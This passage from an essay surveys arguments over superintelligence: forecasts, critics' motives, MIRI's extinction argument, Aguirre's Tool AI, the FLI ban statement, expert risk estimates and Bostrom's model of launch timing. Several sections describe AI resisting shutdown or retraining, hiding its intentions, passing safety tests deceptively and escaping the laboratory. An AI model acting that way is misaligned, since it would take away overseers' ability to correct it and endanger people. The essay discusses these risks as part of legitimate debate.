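The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. It argues that we can call a machine far more intelligent than people even if intelligence, like size, has no single measure. The comparison with size comes from a 2017 paper that jokingly "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. People may be unsure whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but they can still agree that a jumbo jet is.

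That deals with the complaint that intelligence is too vague, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings power, since a brilliant adviser whom nobody obeys may change nothing. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This may be right, but it assumes the persuasive ability that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

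The reply is stronger on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions, while the AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The study and the survey asked different questions, and neither figure shows how much the doctors relied on what they read. Radiology fits the view that adoption will be slower. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

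However, the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on early use of AI by governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, not on change in every hospital. The companies are lightly regulated and good at using AI, and self-improvement would happen inside them. AI could therefore be improving very quickly in a laboratory while most offices looked much as they do today.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress would happen entirely inside the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers need data from field trials to train the next version. If other kinds of AI also have to learn from real use, each round of improvement will have to wait for the last one to reach its users. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular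 practice. On this view, driverless cars have taken decades because current AI needs so much data, and that could change.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement is a long way off is that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for decades, and have relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the past ten years. More research, even by AI, may therefore not produce more new ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen.

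The Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. In May 2026, they wrote that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their case for safety depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well societies prepare. The same month, they also described mounting evidence that AI agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

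### Who gains from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan asks how predicting superintelligence benefits the people who do it. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, spends little time on whether superintelligence is possible. He argues that many of those who warn about it most loudly are also building AI. Their warnings make them look indispensable, and their promises attract investment. The fear that a less careful rival might get there first also makes it seem that there is never time for public debate.

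He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Forecasters often say that human-level AI is five to twenty years away, soon enough to justify spending money now and late enough that nobody has to answer for the forecast. The money then draws researchers away from other kinds of AI, which helps the forecast come true. This argument fits Amodei's much shorter forecast less well, since people will soon be able to check it.

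O'Sullivan also thinks the story distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Handheld devices direct Amazon warehouse workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Moderators, many in poorer countries, watch videos of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them out. He argues that governments now give more attention to hypothetical systems, and cites an American executive order and the European Union's AI Act. But by his own account both also address present harms, so they are weak evidence that governments have been distracted.

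Other critics compare the forecasts with religion or magic. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and in stories about superintelligence: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the flaw is the body, mass unemployment is one of the trials, and the researcher who solves alignment is the saviour. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), say that writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that would remove everything wrong with human institutions.

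Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because real dangers can fit the same pattern. One of Thelot's own examples is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. The list is a good reason to be wary of the next prediction, but it could only contain failed ones, because nobody would be alive to read it if one had come true.

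O'Sullivan's argument has a similar limit, because a claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. A roofer who tells every homeowner that their roof needs replacing makes money when they believe him. His word is no evidence either way about your roof, so you need someone else to inspect it. Similarly, the forecasts of people who run AI companies should carry little weight as testimony, but their motives don't affect the strength of their arguments or of any results that outsiders can check. Good and Vinge also made the central argument decades before these companies existed.

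The critics disagree about the companies' motive. O'Sullivan says it is all about profit. Newport has talked to people connected to the companies, and has come to believe that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' worst behaviour. Arguments about motive can also be used against sceptics. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

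The rest of the critique is still important. Thelot asks who could afford to extend their life or leave their body behind, and that question becomes more pressing if the technology works. O'Sullivan's main demand doesn't depend on the forecasts either, because the public risks giving up money and oversight for nothing if they are false, and the decision is far too important to leave to a few companies if they are true. He suggests that developers should have to show a system is safe before they deploy it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone want much the same things.

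## The case for not building superintelligence, or not yet

People who want governments to ban or at least delay superintelligence have three main arguments. The first is that it would probably kill everyone. The second is that nobody could reverse the decision to build it, whereas waiting leaves both choices open. The third is that even a safe superintelligence would take away things people ought to keep. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and doubt the others.

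### The argument from danger

The best-known version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades. The title leaves out a condition. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, says that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. The argument has four steps:

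1. AI will not stop at human level.
2. A superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently and resist attempts to change them.
3. With current methods, those goals will not be the ones its developers wanted.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to get rid of people, and the ability to do it.

For the first step, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to outplaying every human in three days. MIRI adds that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, a critic commenting on *The Problem* objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and even spotting dogs in pictures. Chess programs took about forty years to get from their first full games to beating the world champion. A defender of the essay agreed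 that the passage was hyperbolic. The speed of this transition matters because a few years with AI at roughly human level would give researchers capable helpers and something realistic to study. The critic thought three years at that level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

People often object to the second step by saying that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says this was his main argument in early 2025, before he had thought much about the subject. MIRI responds with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which presumably feels nothing but keeps finding moves that lead towards a win, whatever its opponent does. MIRI uses the word "goal" to mean only this kind of behaviour. AI companies want systems that can finish long projects,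 which require the same persistence because something always goes wrong.

A superintelligent AI could be hard to correct because, whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. Even without a survival instinct, it would treat attempts to switch it off or retrain it as obstacles, and it would be good at getting around them. This argument is weaker than it looks, though, because a system can work persistently at a task and still stop when asked, as many employees do. Developers would have to train the AI to be willing to stop, so a lot depends on how well training works.

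MIRI thinks training is a poor way to give an AI the goals its developers intend. Developers reward behaviour they like rather than writing goals into the AI, and they mostly can't read the workings of the network that results. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise leave an AI with goals that match the intended ones only under the conditions of training.

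A small difference between a superintelligence's values and human values could be disastrous. A weak system that valued people's safety but not their freedom would be a slightly overprotective assistant, but a superintelligence with the same values could lock everyone up to keep them safe.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI training with evolution proves little unless they deal with the differences. Unlike evolution, developers work to a plan, choosing the training examples, testing the result and trying again. MIRI grants that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both settle on simple solutions that happen to work.

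The most important dispute is over whether developers can rely on testing to keep AI safe. MIRI says you can't learn whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender compares AI to a dragon that will one day be able to burn down the city. However slowly it grows, its owners have to rely on what they learned when it was small. A critic replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that a change of circumstances is only a problem if it makes the safety measures fail. The critic accepts that this could happen if the AI were hiding its intentions.

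Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that the first attempt with a dangerous system has to succeed, but disagrees that earlier experiments teach nothing. But the experiment that would settle the matter is the dangerous one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's argument to test a method for judging whether decision makers understand a risk. They note that when uncertainty is very high, people may have to rely on theoretical arguments instead of measurements.

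The fourth step has two parts. On motive, MIRI argues that a superintelligence could find other uses for the land, water, air and sunlight that people depend on, and that people might build a rival to it. Some economists argue that even a superior partner gains from trade. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. But a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, since doing so would take so few of its resources. Goals that were nearly right might then leave humanity alive but living badly.

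To illustrate how capable a superintelligence could be, MIRI asks readers to imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking a week. It concedes that their experiments would not speed up as much. Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about turning intelligence into power both apply here. MIRI's case is strongest if AI gets very far ahead before anyone notices that its goals are wrong.

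### What waiting preserves

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2026) argues in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* that dangerous superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people can still choose not to create it, but they may have no such choice afterwards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers four later ways to intervene: withholding resources, keeping the economy from becoming fully automated, denying access to weapons, and switching the system off. It finds none of them promising, because a superintelligence could probably get round them all.

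This argument requires a real chance that superintelligence would go badly and some reason to think that waiting would help. It doesn't require MIRI's near-certainty. Economists study choices like this as real options. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, waiting is valuable when a firm can't recover the cost of acting, expects to learn something in the meantime, and will still have a meaningful choice later.

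A rough calculation shows how much depends on the last two conditions. Count a good future with superintelligence as 1 and extinction as 0. Suppose building now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and thirty more years of research would cut it to 5 percent. Building now is then worth 0.8 on average, and waiting is worth 0.95. If the research didn't lower the risk, waiting would also be worth 0.8, and any loss from the delay would make it the worse choice.

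The delay might become permanent. If never building superintelligence also counts as 0, waiting is still better as long as the chance of a permanent delay is below about 16 percent. If never building it counts as 0.5, the limit rises to about 33 percent. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is already quite good should therefore be much more willing to wait. The calculation leaves out everyone who would die in those thirty years of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

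Delay could close off the option of building superintelligence later in several ways. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a forum post, argues that AI progress depends on better chips and fast-growing investment, and that a pause would frighten investors, whose money would be hard to bring back. It concludes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The worry about investors is reasonable, but by the post's own account chips would keep improving. The same project would then become cheaper every year, so a long postponement is more likely than a permanent end. A nuclear war during the delay, or a ban that nobody managed to lift, would be a more lasting obstacle.

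Waiting also works only if nearly everyone does it. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, superintelligence arrives anyway and the careful company has preserved nothing. Continuing to develop AI until it looks dangerous doesn't count as waiting. MIRI rejects that approach because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

Firms often deal with uncertainty by running a small trial before they commit. Today's weaker AI could serve as the trial for superintelligence, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much we can learn from it.

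### What people would lose even if it were safe

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks building superintelligence on the present course would be a mistake even if researchers solved alignment and it did what people wanted. A few companies could take over much of the world's economic activity and gain more power than most governments have. Rival states might go to war to stop one another from building it first. Machines might make most books, music and films.

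The loss Aguirre describes most vividly comes from AI that gives good advice. A chief executive whose competitors use it has to use it too. The advice keeps being right and is much too complicated to check, so eventually the executive only clicks "yes, go ahead". People no longer run the company, even though nobody seized it from them. In the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre writes that people in even the best outcome would be "spoiled, but spoiled children".

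Someone with an incurable illness might happily accept that. People also already live with things that no one can turn off, and Aguirre himself names oil companies, the internet and capitalism. But all of those need human workers and customers, who can strike, boycott or vote. People would have much less bargaining power in an economy that no longer needed them.

Aguirre proposes building what he calls Tool AI instead. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he wants to prevent that combination. He would allow a superhuman system that predicts protein structures, because it does only one thing. A general assistant can be very useful if people direct and check its work. To stop developers from combining all three properties at a superhuman level, he proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train an AI and on how fast it can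 run. Developers of systems that combined the three would also be strictly liable for any harm. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because so few companies make the specialised chips.

The limits would need regular revision. Aguirre notes that better algorithms can reduce the computing power an AI needs, so a fixed cap would allow more capable systems each year. The line has also become harder to draw since he wrote in March 2025, when autonomy was the property that AI most lacked. By May 2026, AI agents could work for very long periods on some tasks. Governments might now have to restrict products that people already use, and Aguirre warns that withdrawing a kind of system once it has spread is exceedingly difficult.

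It is also unclear how much tools could achieve. If MIRI is right that long projects require persistently pursuing a goal, a tool that is safe because it lacks autonomy can't run a long research project by itself. Amodei hopes for a century of medical progress in a decade, but he assumes AI that works alone for weeks. Aguirre expects tools to revolutionise medicine too. They might, but people would have to plan and supervise the work, which would probably make it slower.

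He doesn't ask for a permanent ban. He would allow more independent systems once humanity knew how to build them safely and had decided together to do so.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, set the same two requirements in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable.

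Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives the latest total as 134,015 signatures.

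The first condition addresses the argument from danger, and the second gives people a say in what they might lose. The prohibition covers only AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it is narrower than Aguirre's proposal, which would also stop AGI. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met. If MIRI is right that nobody can properly test a theory of alignment without building the dangerous system, scientists might never reach the required consensus, and a prohibition meant to be temporary could last indefinitely. That is a reason to worry if, as Bostrom argues, never developing advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe.

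### Expert estimates of the risk

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called for a pause and put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). A month earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about AI that improves itself.

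Axios also gives figures from Hinton and Amodei. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes one from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI.

| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction, if governments don't respond aggressively and soon |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI |
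| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Amodei's figure could include disasters that most people survive, Hubinger's stops after ten years, and MIRI's would no longer apply if governments acted on the warning. Hinton's own estimate has also varied, and in April 2024 he put the risk at more than 50 percent.

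The numbers express how strongly a person believes something and aren't based on any measured rate of superintelligence killing people. A weather forecaster who says "10 percent" can earn trust over the years if it rains on about one in ten of those days. No one can build such a record for human extinction, and a safe decade wouldn't prove Hubinger's estimate wrong. Axios observes that an AI researcher may say 10 percent to mean enormous uncertainty, while the public hears something more like a warning from Boeing's head of safety. The public has a point, since few people would board a plane whose engineers didn't know whether it would crash.

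Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on their starting point. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, a forum post, started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, and guessed that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years was one in ten million. Hubinger's figure for AI alone is at least a million times higher. The record of other mammals is a poor guide to the risk from AI, because none of them has tried to build a superintelligence.

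Small differences in confidence also compound. Someone who gives each of MIRI's four steps a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole argument a 13 percent chance. At 80 percent a step the result is 41 percent, and at 98 percent it is 92 percent. The total risk would be higher if AI could also kill everyone in some other way. People who find each step fairly plausible can therefore reach any estimate from Hubinger's to Irving's.

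Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have read the same arguments, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Researchers at leading AI conferences, a wider group, were less alarmed. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

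An estimate like Irving's does show that someone who has worked on the problem for years doesn't think the danger is remote, and it can help people compare possible responses. Gowers points out that lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is the same whether the risk starts at 10 percent or at 50.

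## The case for building it soon despite the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and old age that a superintelligence might be able to cure. A year's delay therefore means up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses these deaths to argue for moving quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does. His argument shocked readers who knew him for his warnings about AI.

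Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live. A bypass operation could kill them, but if it works they gain years of better health. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, though the disease might kill them first. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly that position, because ageing is fatal too.

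He argues from a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist but not of those who might exist later. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. This is a big change from his 2013 paper, which judged extinction mainly by the future lives it would prevent. He leaves that impersonal perspective for future work.

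### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

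Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for better or worse lives:

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

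Here m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years means a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If life after the launch were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

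These formulas cover only the risk that everyone dies. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that describing a 97 percent risk as acceptable could be highly misleading, although he had used the heading "Acceptable AI-risk" for these figures. His reason was that the test shows only that average life expectancy would rise.

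### How long to wait

Most people who oppose an immediate launch want time for safety research, so Bostrom adds time to the model. Suppose research lowers the risk at a continuous rate r, from p<sub>0</sub> today to p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup> after t years. The expected years of life for someone alive today are then

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

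The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of still being alive at the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the years they would then gain. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero shows that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, r is about 0.105. With m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, the threshold is 18.6 percent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the wait Bostrom reports.

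At a 50 percent risk, a year of research lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of people die during that year. At an 18.6 percent risk, a year of research lowers it by only about 2 points, which just offsets the deaths of people whom a launch would probably have saved.

If research makes no progress, the threshold goes back to 97 percent, because waiting doesn't lower the risk. Very slow progress also favours launching early. A 50 percent risk that falls by only 1 percent a year never justifies waiting in this model. Very fast progress makes the wait short. If the same risk halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research lowers it slowly but usefully. For a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 31.4 years. His table lists 14.3, an error that a LessWrong commenter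 pointed out.

Research brings the actual risk closer each year to the level set by the model's rule, so the recommended delay doesn't stay at three years for ever, as another commenter thought it might.

The model can also overturn the earlier case for waiting, which assumed that thirty years of research would cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent but did not count the people who would die in the meantime. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching now gives people alive today an average of 1,120 years of life, while waiting gives them about 650, because more than half of them would die before the launch.

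But far fewer than half of the people alive today are likely to die in the next thirty years. The model gives a child and a 90-year-old the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, and this rate is only about 0.75 percent because most people aren't yet old. If we put that rate into Bostrom's formula, the threshold in the first example falls from 18.6 percent to 6 percent, and the wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right answers are somewhere between those two sets of results. In the second example, launching now would still beat waiting thirty years, but by much less.

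At the actual death rate, and counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. With Bostrom's death rate, the threshold would be 2.5 points.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then discounts future benefits, as many economists do, treating them as worth less the later they arrive. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97 percent to 44 percent.

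Better lives after the launch would give people a stronger reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With 3 percent discounting and risk falling by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34 percent, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future.

The last change accounts for extra years being worth less as a life gets longer. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Bostrom represents this caution with the function u(x) = x<sup>0.74</sup>/0.74, where x is the amount of life a person gets. He bases it on health economists' studies of how people value a longer life. Someone with this function would refuse that coin toss. But if they had 40 years left, they would accept a toss where heads gave them a little over 102 years, leaving discounting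 aside. Many people would surely refuse that too.

The table shows how long the model recommends waiting. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the model counts | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Plus 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
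| Plus lives twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Plus extra years losing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When research is slow, the calculated wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on how much people value later years and how good they expect life to be. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The waits in the middle column vary less, but the 8.4-year wait in its last row still means launching with a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

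### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

In the model so far, someone could launch AGI at any time, and safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom next separates the period before AGI is built from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. During the pause, researchers could test AGI itself instead of only weaker systems and have it help with their research, so he expects safety to improve much faster at first.

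In his main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years of the pause, and at 25 percent for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. At the 5 percent rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains.

Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk would be 50 percent if it were launched today, and research lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. In the model, the best pause before launch is then 1.3 years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

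He also thinks an early pause could backfire. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might also advance explosively once it ended.

The recommended pause lasts 1.3 years because Bostrom assumed that fast progress on safety would last that long. Nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make a real AGI safe. The model also includes the risk of AI killing everyone only at launch. If a finished system could escape from the laboratory or deceive the people testing it, the danger would begin during the pause, and hurrying to build AGI would bring that danger sooner.

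Bostrom also models safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20 percent risk fails one test in five. The decision maker doesn't know the initial risk, and launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails. With AGI five years away and the same rates of progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. The improvement is modest partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. But he also assumes that a dangerous system can't learn to pass them, an assumption MIRI doubts.

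### Why the old and the sick might want to hurry

The best date for the world's population as a whole may be bad for many individuals. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then under Bostrom's basic formula someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left almost thirteen years. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so an earlier date may also be better for them.

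Governments sometimes give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, an approach that philosophers call prioritarian. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people would count for more. But it could favour a later one if we consider old people fortunate to have already had long lives.

Bostrom rejects that way of counting. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just from having lived for less time.

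A similar view is that a life is complete at about seventy. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best launch date significantly later, since young people would have much more to lose than old people would have to gain. But he thinks long lives seem less valuable mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

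This is a good reason to doubt that life loses its value at seventy, but it doesn't show that old people would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

### Future generations

Most critics object to the person-affecting view itself. Philosophy, et cetera's *against person affecting views* (2009) describes a world where everyone has been sterilised, so there will be no future generations. People are unhappy about it but carry on with their lives. If only the interests of existing people matter, the sterilisation is bad mainly because it upsets them. The post argues that the world as a whole matters too, since an event can be bad without harming anyone in particular.

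The person-affecting view has some appeal, because people who are never born can't miss the lives they might have had. Views that count all possible people have awkward results of their own, since they can require enormous sacrifices from people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

Changing one number in Bostrom's formula shows how much this choice matters. If we care only about whether humanity survives, we should replace the rate at which individuals die with the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent and a successful launch would remove it. If the AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. In Bostrom's version, the best time was after 9.4 years, when the risk was 18.6 percent.

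Even a little concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With an initial extinction risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

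Another critic said Bostrom's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. This is partly right, because although they would have rejected any gamble with less than about a 3 percent chance of success under the now-or-never test, they would have accepted one with a 5 percent chance, leaving a 95 percent chance that none of us would ever have been born.

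Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethical view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on preventing climate change than on services for people today, and they leave debts for later generations to pay. His critic agreed that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether they exist.

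The critic's argument is stronger than Bostrom's here. Bostrom shows that few people count every possible future person equally, but the 10 percent calculation doesn't depend on equal counting.

### What people want and whether they agree

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model ignores much of what existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

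Bostrom answered the point about children by saying that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might accept an earlier one for hers. This argument works if people only want their relatives to live longer. But most parents also want their children to outlive them and perhaps to have children of their own, and extinction would prevent both. Bostrom answered the point about wanting to understand the world by saying that most people already don't understand most technology, and that AI could explain things better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of extinction risk he had put off.

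Haggstrom suggests in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would find this trade-off absurd. He doubts they would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, let alone 20 or 95 percent. He calls it paternalism to argue that they misunderstand their own interests and so should be given a longer life at a 95 percent risk that everyone dies.

Hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and this is some evidence for his view. If years of life are all that matter, even a 3 percent chance of another 1,400 years is worth 42 years, and nobody else has to risk dying for it. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, and he attributes the lack of interest mainly to social obstacles. People may also think the chance is far below 3 percent,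 or they may not want centuries of extra life as much as Bostrom's model assumes.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

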